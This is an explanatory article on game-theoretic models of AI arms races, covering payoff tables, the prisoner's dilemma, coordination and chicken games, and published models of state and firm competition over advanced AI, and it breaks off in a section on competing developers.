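# Game-theoretic models of how governments and publics could steer advanced AI, and what they can show

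## What a strategic model of AI policy contains

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which one party's best choice depends on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set it out in 1944. Economists use it to study price wars and auctions, and political scientists use it to study arms races and treaties. Over roughly the last decade, a small group of researchers has used it to study how governments, companies and citizens will handle advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They ask, for example, whether two rival states would both rush to build a powerful and risky system, and whether a regulator could slow down its own country's companies without giving the lead to another country's. A *government game* is any game-theoretic model of AI policy in which at least one player is a government choosing a policy.

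These models differ from ordinary cost-benefit analysis because they account for how each party's choice depends on what others choose. A government planning a flood wall needs to forecast a river, which can't anticipate the government's decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* calls this a parametric problem, a choice made against a passive world. A government setting limits on AI has to guess what a rival government will do, while the rival is also trying to guess what it will do.

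### Two governments, one table

In this example, two governments, A and B, each choose between racing and restraint. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible, with some loss of safety. Restraint means going slower, pausing or accepting limits. Each government chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are illustrative payoffs that show how much each outcome is worth to each government, with A's payoff first.

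| | B: restraint | B: racing |
|---|---|---|
| **A: restraint** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A: racing** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B holds back, A gets 6 for restraint and 8 for racing. If B races, A gets 2 for restraint and 4 for racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 4 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held back. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium of this table, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

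This is the prisoner's dilemma. Textbooks write the four payoffs as T (temptation, here 8), R (reward, 6), P (punishment, 4) and S (the sucker's payoff, 2), and any table of this kind with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), credit for the game usually goes to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that had recruited mathematicians to study military strategy. Albert Tucker came up with the story about two prisoners to explain the game to psychologists.

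The argument so far depends only on the order of the payoffs. Both governments would still race if 8, 6, 4 and 2 were replaced with a million, 7, 3 and minus 50. The sizes start to matter once a player has to weigh the probabilities of different outcomes.

### Changing the numbers

If racing by either country also creates some risk of a disaster that would hurt both, with an expected loss of 3 points each, then both payoffs drop by 3 in every cell except mutual restraint.

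| | B: restraint | B: racing |
|---|---|---|
| **A: restraint** | 6, 6 | −1, 5 |
| **A: racing** | 5, −1 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does (6 against 5), but still prefers to race if B races (1 against −1). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, which makes this a coordination game. Researchers often call this version a stag hunt, or an assurance game because each side needs reassurance.

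How much reassurance A needs about B depends on the expected loss from disaster, *k*. In the original table, racing was worth 2 points more than restraint whatever the other side did. Restraint by A avoids the loss from disaster only if B also holds back, because otherwise B's racing creates the danger anyway. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, restraint is A's better choice when *q* × *k* is greater than 2. A must therefore be more than two-thirds confident in B's restraint if *k* is 3, but only more than 40 per cent confident if *k* is 5. If *k* is 2 or less, no degree of confidence is enough, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma (a borderline one if *k* is exactly 2).

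A government with no idea what its rival will do might treat restraint and racing as equally likely, and then restraint is its better choice only if *k* exceeds 4. When *k* is between 2 and 4, mutual restraint is stable and better for everyone, but racing is the safer choice for a government that can't predict its rival. Theorists call racing the risk-dominant equilibrium in that range.

A third game results if the same 3-point loss applies only in the cell of the original table where both countries race. This version assumes that a country racing alone can be careful, and that only a close race produces disasters.

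| | B: restraint | B: racing |
|---|---|---|
| **A: restraint** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A: racing** | 8, 2 | 1, 1 |

This game is called chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each government prefers to race if its rival will hold back, but to hold back if its rival will race. The game in the table has two equilibria in which one government races and the other holds back. In a third, each government chooses at random, racing with probability two-thirds, so both race four times in nine.

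A policy that works in one of these games can backfire in another. If A convinces B that A will hold back, B's best reply is to hold back too in the coordination game, but to race in chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma, B races whether or not it is convinced. If both governments would rather race each other than hold back together (as they would if 3 replaced 6 in the first table), the game is called deadlock, and they have no shared interest in restraint that diplomats could use.

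An essay in the Yale Review of International Studies (2018) sorted possible Chinese–American rivalry over AI into these four games, but it makes two easy mistakes. It describes cooperation as the dominant strategy in a stag hunt, where restraint against a racing rival yields the worst payoff. It also concludes that a rational player in chicken should expect to cooperate, although mutual restraint is not an equilibrium in that game, since either side could do better by racing while the other holds back.

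Many other tables are possible. When each player strictly ranks all four outcomes, there are 144 strategically distinct two-by-two games, 12 of them symmetric, meaning that the game looks the same from either player's position. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) matches races for AI capability to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken, and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. The researchers also had a language model, GPT-5.1, sort a large catalogue of AI risks. The 604 risks that involved real strategic interaction fitted about three of six standard games each. The researchers had asked for an inclusive sorting, so this figure probably overstates the ambiguity. Still, a verbal description of a race rarely contains enough information to settle which table applies, since the answer can depend on a single payoff.

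### Timing, repetition and information

In the tables, each government chooses without knowing what the other has chosen. Such a game is called simultaneous even if A commits to a policy in March and B in June, as long as B has not found out what A did. If B does find out before choosing, the analyst draws a tree instead of a table and reasons backwards from the last move.

That change affects the three games differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, B races whatever A does, so A races too. In the coordination game, A can safely hold back, because B will see this and do the same, preferring 6 to 5. In chicken, the first mover has the advantage, because once A is visibly and irrevocably racing, B can only choose between 2 for holding back and 1 for racing.

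Whether the game is repeated matters even more. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and they did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, whose equilibrium concept was under test, replied that a long series of rounds is a different game from a single one. He sketched a strategy now known as the grim trigger, in which a player holds back until the other side races once, then races in every later round.

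The first table shows when that threat works. A government that cheats gains 2 points now (8 instead of 6) and loses 2 points in every later round (4 instead of 6). If another round follows each one with probability *d*, the expected number of later rounds is *d*/(1 − *d*). The threat holds as long as that number is at least one, so *d* must be at least one-half. If everyone knows which round is the last, the threat fails. Governments will race in the final round because no later round remains in which to punish them. Since they will race then whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A modeller who assumes a known last round therefore rules out cooperation that an open-ended model would allow. The threat also depends on verification, meaning that each side can check what the other has done.

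A strategic model also specifies what the players know about each other's aims. In a prisoner's dilemma, the case for racing requires each player to know only its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the dilemma makes clear. In a coordination game, the other player's payoffs matter too, because even a government that prefers mutual restraint will race if it suspects that its rival's payoffs are those of the first table. Models with incomplete information represent this suspicion by giving each player probabilities over what the others want.

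### Who counts as a player

Each table above has a row for "A", which treats a country as one actor. This is the unitary state assumption. Its classic statement is by a critic, Allison (1968), who wrote in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the standard approach to foreign policy treats the nation as a single rational decision-maker with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of each option's consequences. He granted that this shorthand is productive but complained that analysts forget they are using it.

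Allison asked readers to imagine watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. Most would assume that one player was following a plan. But the pieces might belong to semi-independent organisations, each moving its own set by routine, or several people with different goals might bargain over every move. He applied both alternatives to the American blockade of Cuba in 1962. It is easier to show that states are not unitary than to build an equally usable model that reflects this. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of all three of his models and concluded that they needed substantial reformulation.

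The most influential attempt is the two-level game, in which a leader negotiates with foreign governments and domestic groups at the same time. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, built it around the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output, the United States agreed to free domestic oil prices, and Japan agreed to make new efforts towards 7 per cent growth. Putnam argued that each government agreed because a powerful minority within it already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and could not have won without their pressure. A table with one payoff for "Germany" cannot represent this mechanism, and Putnam suggested treating "the state" as a plural noun.

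Game theory can treat a country as a player. Many theorists follow the economist Paul Samuelson in defining utility as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently makes more likely. They do so to let the theory cover "a person, a bear, a bee, a firm or a country", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory. But if an analyst infers a government's payoffs from its past actions, the model will fit those actions perfectly by construction, so the fit is no evidence for the model.

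A modeller must also decide whether to treat AI developers as separate players or as part of the state. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) treats them as part of the state, assuming that countries guide their firms' decisions. This is reasonable where a government can direct its firms, but elsewhere it overstates what the government can do.

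Publics are harder to model as players. In a vote that needs thirteen people to succeed, turning out benefits a supporter only if exactly twelve others do, and in a national electorate one person almost never changes the result. This is a reason to leave citizens out as players and include public opinion in the payoffs, as a loss to a government that ignores it. But opinion then becomes a fixed number, when in reality politicians, companies and campaigners all work to change it.

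### From arms races to AI

The practice of putting rival powers into such tables developed alongside nuclear weapons. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that nuclear war is less likely when neither side can strike first and destroy the other's ability to strike back, and that equal arsenals do not by themselves make it less likely. Allison noted that Schelling supported this by calculating what a rational opponent would do in each situation, rather than by surveying past crises.

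Later work applied the method to arms races in general. In 1978, Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe, especially when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson argued in 1985 that whether a strategy for ending an arms race succeeds depends on which game underlies the race. AI researchers adopted both ideas. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of competing AI developers in 2016, and the Yale Review of International Studies essay drew on both their work and the arms-control literature.

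Models inherited from nuclear strategy do not fit AI perfectly. A nuclear arsenal is dangerous mainly if it is used, but the Yale essay compares an AI race to two countries rushing to finish a bomb when merely completing it might cause a catastrophe. AI modellers therefore attach a loss to racing itself, as in the second and third tables. AI also has both civilian and military uses, so Jervis's problem of telling defence from offence is probably worse than it was for missiles.

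### What a model is for

All of these models rest on assumptions their makers know to be false. Clarke and Primo argue in *Modernizing Political Science* that scholars should judge a model by its usefulness for a particular purpose, not solely by whether its predictions come true. They compare models to maps, which are partial and of limited accuracy but still get people where they are going. In *The Modeling Enterprise in International Relations*, they give the unitary state as one example of a false but useful assumption. Lauderdale (2012), reviewing their book *A Model Discipline*, found the larger points compelling but disagreed about what readers should demand of a theoretical model. Those demands should depend on the strength of the claim, which varies widely across models of AI policy.

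The most modest claim is that something can happen. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation, which Çevik (2025) describes as "a possible way that something could happen in principle". The first table gives such an explanation of how two governments that would both prefer restraint can still both race, with no malice or miscalculation on either side. This requires a valid derivation and assumptions that are not absurd, but no data about Washington or Beijing. Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, distinguishes possible from actual explanations and treats a model as evidence for claims about them. To explain why two particular governments actually raced, an analyst would also want minutes, memoranda or interviews showing that officials held the preferences and beliefs in the table.

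A stronger claim is about direction, such as whether restraint becomes more or less likely when the risk rises or a rival becomes easier to monitor. Economists call this comparative statics. Testing such a claim requires evidence in which conditions vary. An experimenter can change one payoff and watch what people do, while a historian has to find cases in which one condition changed and the rest stayed roughly the same. Modellers can do part of the checking by changing the other assumptions and seeing whether the direction stays the same. In the tables above, a larger loss from disaster widens the range of beliefs under which restraint is the better choice, in both the coordination game and chicken. Reassuring a rival has opposite effects in the two games, so its effect can't be relied on without knowing which game is being played.

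Forecasting is the most demanding use of a model. A forecaster needs payoffs for a particular government at a particular date, and the Yale essay concedes that governments probably cannot quantify the risks and benefits they perceive. If a game has several equilibria, the forecaster also needs a theory of which one the players will reach, because the payoff table alone is compatible with both racing and restraint. The best evidence that a model can forecast is a track record of predictions written down before the decision, scored afterwards, and compared with a crude rule, such as expecting each government to continue last year's policy.

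## Theory: two states deciding whether to race or hold back

A race is dangerous only if going faster means taking less care, so a model of a race has to specify how much speed developers gain for a given loss of safety. Many later modellers started from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. Its players are rival development teams, which could be companies or states.

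### Trading safety for speed

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. It is the team's loss if a rival succeeds divided by its loss in a disaster, with both losses measured from its own success. A government that detests its rival still has an enmity of only 0.1 if it thinks a disaster would be ten times worse than the rival's success.

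In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose *n* teams all choose the same safety level *s*, and one considers cutting its own slightly. Each unit cut raises its chance of winning by 1/µ, and beating a rival to a working AI is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case each unit cut adds directly to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1. Two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) with µ at 1.5 therefore choose a safety level of 0.75 and accept a 25 per cent chance of disaster.

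When teams know more, the calculation gets longer, but it still gives an exact formula for the risk. With µ at 2, the chances of disaster are:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer, and extra competitors usually make it more dangerous. But extra competitors can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 4, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. This is because only weak teams skimp on safety in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

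Surprisingly, the danger rises when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, but it then wins only if all the other teams are weak too. If all capabilities are public, the leader bases its precautions on its lead over the runner-up, and two strong teams that are level will both drop their precautions. Public knowledge can sometimes be less dangerous than private knowledge, though. When enmity and µ are both 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if all capabilities are public.

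### Luck and secrecy

In that model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the players two states and added luck. A state that leads by some margin, after subtracting safety from capability, wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where *m* is what they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 wins 73 per cent of the time if *m* is 5 and 98 per cent of the time if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns back into the one from 2013.

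When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gives a state little advantage, so both states take more care. Luck also changes the effect of openness. In the main numerical example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6, and is safer below that. If the outcome is largely chance, two states that know they are level have less reason to take risks, and with openness a weak state can still see that it is too far behind to catch up by taking them.

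A government deciding whether to reveal its progress would therefore need to know how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low early in research and rises as the goal becomes clearer, using the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would finish, and its spending rose steeply. This history fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because they chose the example to illustrate the model and had no independent measure of *m*.

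They also relaxed the assumption that only the winner's carelessness matters. If the losing state also runs dangerous tests during the race, both states take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

### One choice, two possible games

Abraham and colleagues replaced the sliding scale of safety with a choice between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The countries compete to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic and military importance. They assume that AGI will certainly arrive and that exactly one country will get it first.

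The first country receives *A* and the other receives *B*, which covers whatever it gains by adopting the technology later. If both countries choose the same programme, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the baseline country still gets there first with probability *x*, which is less than one-half. Acceleration by either country costs both of them *c*, which stands for the expected harm from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers. The expected payoffs are:

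- (*A* + *B*)/2 for each country if both choose baseline;
- (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* for a country that accelerates alone;
- *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* for a baseline country whose rival accelerates;
- (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* for each country if both accelerate.

Let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.25. If *c* is 1, the table is:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
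| **Country 1: accelerated** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since accelerating is better whatever the other country does. If *c* is 3, the table becomes:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Now baseline is the best reply to baseline, and the countries are in a coordination game. Breaking ranks raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

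(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

With these figures, the left-hand side is 0.25 × 8 = 2. A 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth minus 20 points would put *c* exactly on the boundary.

The condition depends on the ratio between the danger and the prize. If AGI were ten times as valuable and ten times as dangerous, *A*, *B* and *c* would all be ten times larger and the game would stay the same. Larger stakes favour restraint only if the danger grows faster than the first-mover advantage.

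One assumption that strongly affects the model's results is that *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If mutual acceleration lowered each side's payoff in the first table by an extra 3 points, the game would become chicken, although Abraham and colleagues call the conditions for chicken generally unrealistic for AGI. They list the constant *c* among the assumptions that later work could change.

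The other assumption is that both countries suffer *c* even if the careful one gets to AGI first. Holding back therefore doesn't reduce the danger once a rival has accelerated, and the best response is always to accelerate too. If both suffered *c* only when an accelerating country won, mutual restraint would become stable once *c* exceeded 2.67 rather than 2. If *c* exceeded 8, a country would do better to hold back even against an accelerating rival.

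### Many rounds before the breakthrough

Countries can revise their programmes from year to year, so Abraham and colleagues also built a repeated version of the game. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, in which case the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each gets *C* if both hold to baseline and *D* if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets *F* and the other gets *E*. When AGI does arrive, the payoffs are those of the single-round game and the game ends.

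If each country has to pick one programme and keep it until the end, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, if *c* is 1 and *p* is 0.8, AGI is five rounds away on average and the left-hand side is 0.25. Restraint is then stable only if the payoff per round from steady development is at least 0.25 higher than the payoff from accelerating alone. This is hard to satisfy, because a country that pulls ahead would normally expect a higher payoff in the rounds before AGI arrives.

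A longer wait for AGI makes interim returns count for more, so it makes restraint easier only if those returns favour restraint. When *c* is 3 and accelerating brings slightly higher interim returns, a longer wait makes restraint harder to sustain. Abraham and colleagues' conclusion that a long wait makes restraint easier therefore doesn't hold in every case.

Countries that can react to each other do better. Under the grim trigger described earlier, restraint survives if

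*c* + (*p*/(1 − *p*)) × (*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

Suppose the interim returns alone form a prisoner's dilemma, with *F* at 1.5, *C* at 1, *D* at 0.5 and *E* at 0, so that each country would accelerate if there were no threat. When *c* is 1 and *p* is 0.8, the left-hand side is 3 and the right-hand side is 1.2, so the threat works.

The two sides of the condition are equal when *p* is one-half, so with these numbers restraint lasts only while the countries expect AGI to be more than two rounds away. Abraham and colleagues hold *p* constant but note that it might change as knowledge builds up. If *p* falls, an agreement that was stable for years could fail when AGI looks close, even if neither country's aims had changed.

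In this model *p* is also the same whatever the countries do. Acceleration changes who gets AGI first but not when it arrives, so restraint gives no extra time for safety research. The model therefore leaves out the reason many people favour a slowdown.

### A race already under way

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion from a model in which two players choose when to deploy AGI. A player about to deploy compares being first with being second. If a catastrophe would ruin both players equally, the harm appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so a worse catastrophe does not make either player wait. Both deploy for fear of coming second, even when the expected value of deploying is negative. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region" and finds that it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

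The same cancellation appears in the right-hand columns of the two tables above. Against an accelerating rival, a state gets 5 from accelerating and 3 from holding back when *c* is 1, and 3 and 1 when *c* is 3, so accelerating is better by 2 each time. Tan says his result differs from that of Abraham and colleagues because they study the decision before a race starts, whereas his players assume the rival will accelerate.

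His result is therefore a warning that stopping late is hard, and does not refute the claim that danger can make early restraint stable. The cancellation also requires that waiting leaves the risk unchanged. If one side's delay would lead the other to delay, or would make the eventual system safer, the harm no longer cancels out. Tan proposes changing the payoffs by making whoever deploys liable for the full harm to both players, or by making the winner share the prize.

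### A moratorium that someone still wins

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argued that self-interest could lead states to stop developing superintelligence. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in October 2025 to prohibit it. In their model a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race, with a safety level *s* of 0.85 and hence a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or to pause, with a safety level of 1. State *i*'s expected utility against state *j* is

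P(*i* wins) × [*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)*L*] + P(*i* loses) × [*s*ⱼ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)*L*].

The first bracket is the value of winning, which is 1 if all goes well and −*L* in a catastrophe (*L* is written *C* in the original). The second is the value of losing, where *W* measures the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, losing without a catastrophe is worth nothing. The chance of winning follows the same curve as in Emery-Xu and colleagues, with σ in place of 1/*m*, so luck matters more when σ is higher.

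When the states are level, *W* is 1, σ is 0.2 and *L* is 1, the payoffs are:

| | State 2: pause | State 2: race |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1: pause** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.22, 0.48 |
| **State 1: race** | 0.48, 0.22 | 0.28, 0.28 |

Pausing is narrowly the best reply to a pause, and racing is the best reply to a race. More generally, a state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

*L* ≥ (*W*/(1 − *s*)) × (1 − exp(−(1 − *s*)/σ)) × *r* − 1,

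where *r* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. It prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

*L* ≥ (*sW*/(1 − *s*)) × (exp((1 − *s*)/σ) − 1) × *r* − 1.

When the two states are level, *r* is one-half and the thresholds are 0.76 and 2.16. Below 0.76, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the thresholds, the states face a coordination game called Trust. Above 2.16, in Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever the other does. If σ falls to 0.1, so that a small edge counts for more, the thresholds rise to 1.59 and 8.86. A state would then pause without reassurance only if a catastrophe were almost nine times as bad as victory is good.

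The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state is ahead of the other. Suppose the frontrunner's lead gives it a 73 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, and σ is 0.2. If *L* is between 0.70 and 1.57, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, whatever the other does. When *L* is 1, a mutual pause can be stable between equal states, but here only the frontrunner pauses. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of risky technology races, by contrast, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

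The word "moratorium" is misleading here, because a state that pauses in this model keeps developing superintelligence, but with maximum safety. This removes all risk of catastrophe, and its only downside is slower development. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them builds superintelligence even when both pause. Each gets 0.5 from a mutual pause because it has an even chance of winning safely.

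Real abstention, meaning a ban under which neither state builds anything, would be harder to sustain. Suppose that living without superintelligence is still worth 0.5 to each state and that a lone violator is certain to win. Breaking the ban is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*L*, so the ban is stable only if *L* is above 2.33, rather than 0.76. If living without superintelligence is worth 0.2, *L* must be above 4.33.

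The result also depends on giving states only two options. If the states are level, σ is 0.2 and *L* is 1, a state that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.95 while the other pauses raises its payoff from 0.500 to 0.506, so the pause is no longer stable. If states can reduce safety by any amount, full safety is stable only when *L* is at least 1.5 with σ at 0.2, or at least 4 with σ at 0.1.

Once the payoffs are rescaled, this game is the public-information game of Emery-Xu and colleagues restricted to two options, with enmity equal to *W*/(1 + *L*). They proved that their version has a single equilibrium in pure strategies, so the two stable outcomes of the Trust world come from the restriction. Roussel and colleagues defend it by arguing that governments choose between coarse policies. This is reasonable if a small breach would be as visible as a large one.

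In the formulas, the 15 per cent figure sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. If the risk is 5 per cent instead, the states are level and σ is 0.2, the thresholds are 1.21 and 1.70. A safer race makes a mutual pause harder to reach, but it also lowers the point at which a state would pause alone, because racing then gives the rival little head start.

### Is the prize worth having?

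The argument for racing rests mostly on what the winner and loser would get. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the argument from four assumptions before attacking it: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else; national security depends on who controls it; and some other state is already racing or soon will be.

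Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew this conclusion in 2024, writing that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". That year, a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Critics also cite a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as an argument for racing. His more recent essay, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites, is titled *We must pace the frontier*, so the earlier one may not represent his current position.

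Supporters of racing answer the charge of recklessness by arguing that slowing down could delay safety work too. Researchers may need powerful systems to learn how to control them, and those systems may do some of the research themselves. Supporters also argue that developing these systems earlier would bring the medical and economic benefits sooner.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed. They argue that these assumptions make racing a bad idea for three reasons. First, a rival that expected to lose everything would have reason to attack before the project was finished. Second, losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be fatal to the state that built it. Loss of control would also be more likely, because an advantage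 can be decisive only if capabilities jump too quickly for rivals to keep up, and a fast jump leaves little time to develop controls. Third, the few people in charge of such a system could overpower their own country's institutions.

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it is more than 11 per cent confident that its rival will too, so they think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

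They concede that fear of a rival can still justify building. A government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back, should go ahead if it considers the two outcomes equally bad. Better verification would change that decision by bringing the chance that China builds one below 10 per cent.

Their argument is strongest on loss of control, which would hurt a government whatever its politics. The danger to domestic institutions falls on citizens and the opposition, so it lowers a country's payoff in the table only if the people making the decision count it as a loss, and some of them might gain power instead. A model that treats the state as a single player leaves out that possibility.

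Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the decisive advantage may never arrive. Each step in AI capability might give only a modest edge over the step before, so dominance would require a very long lead. Leads are hard to keep when rivals can copy a model's behaviour or steal the model itself. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, they put the leading companies at level two or three, while only the top level would stop the best-resourced state attackers. Rapid self-improvement could create a longer lead, but it would also raise the chance that no human ends up in control.

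They make this part of their case with a series of payoff tables. The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Then they lower the lone racer's payoff to 3 because of the doubts about a decisive advantage, and say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

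In the third table, racing gives the same payoff as restraint if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and a better one if the rival races (1 against 0), so a government with any doubt about its rival would still race. For this to be a coordination game, the lone racer's payoff would have to be below 3, or mutual restraint would have to be worth more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation has benefits of its own, such as shared safety research, and their conclusion depends on that argument.

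Doubts about a decisive advantage also weaken part of the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. If being first brings only a modest lead, a state has less temptation to race, but its rival also has less reason to start a war over that lead. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, *A* − *B* and *c* both fall, and the game changes only if the ratio between them changes.

### The payoffs decide the answer

One way to compare these positions is by how confident a government must be that its rival will hold back before it does better by holding back too.

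| Payoffs | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues, *c* = 1 | No level is enough |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, third table | No level is enough, and certainty gives a tie |
| Roussel and colleagues, level states, σ = 0.2, *L* = 1 | Above 70% |
| Abraham and colleagues, *c* = 3 | Above 67% |
| Katzke and Futerman | Above 11% |
| Roussel and colleagues, level states, σ = 0.2, *L* = 3 | None |

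The players are equally rational in every row of the table. The answers differ because the modellers put different values on racing alone and on holding back while a rival races. A modeller who expects a lone winner to gain lasting dominance at little risk will get the result at the top of the table, while one who expects the winner to lose control of its own system will get a result near the bottom. Game theory can show what follows from either belief, but it can't show which is right, because the payoffs are inputs to the models.

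Very little evidence supports those inputs. Abraham and colleagues leave *A*, *B* and *c* as symbols, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider only how their numbers rank. Roussel and colleagues took their 15 per cent risk from surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. They argue that governments' estimates of *L* are rising, but do not estimate its size.

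The two governments may also disagree about the payoffs, although Abraham and colleagues assume that they share an assessment. Suppose one government believes that *c* is 1 and the other believes that it is 3, and each knows what the other thinks. The first will accelerate whatever the second does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but its best reply to a rival that accelerates is to accelerate too, so both race. In this model, restraint can be stable only if the danger is common knowledge between the two governments.

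## Theory: competing developers and what a government can change

The models in the previous section treat each country as a single player, but companies build most advanced AI. A government that wants these companies to slow down has to change what is profitable for them. A second group of models therefore makes the companies the players and treats public policy as one of the conditions they compete under.

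### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when profit-seeking firms would voluntarily slow down. Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutional preparedness, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both face the same hazard rate λ, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

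Until then, a firm earns profit at the rate

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is larger than β, so that progress by both firms raises the profits of both. Firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

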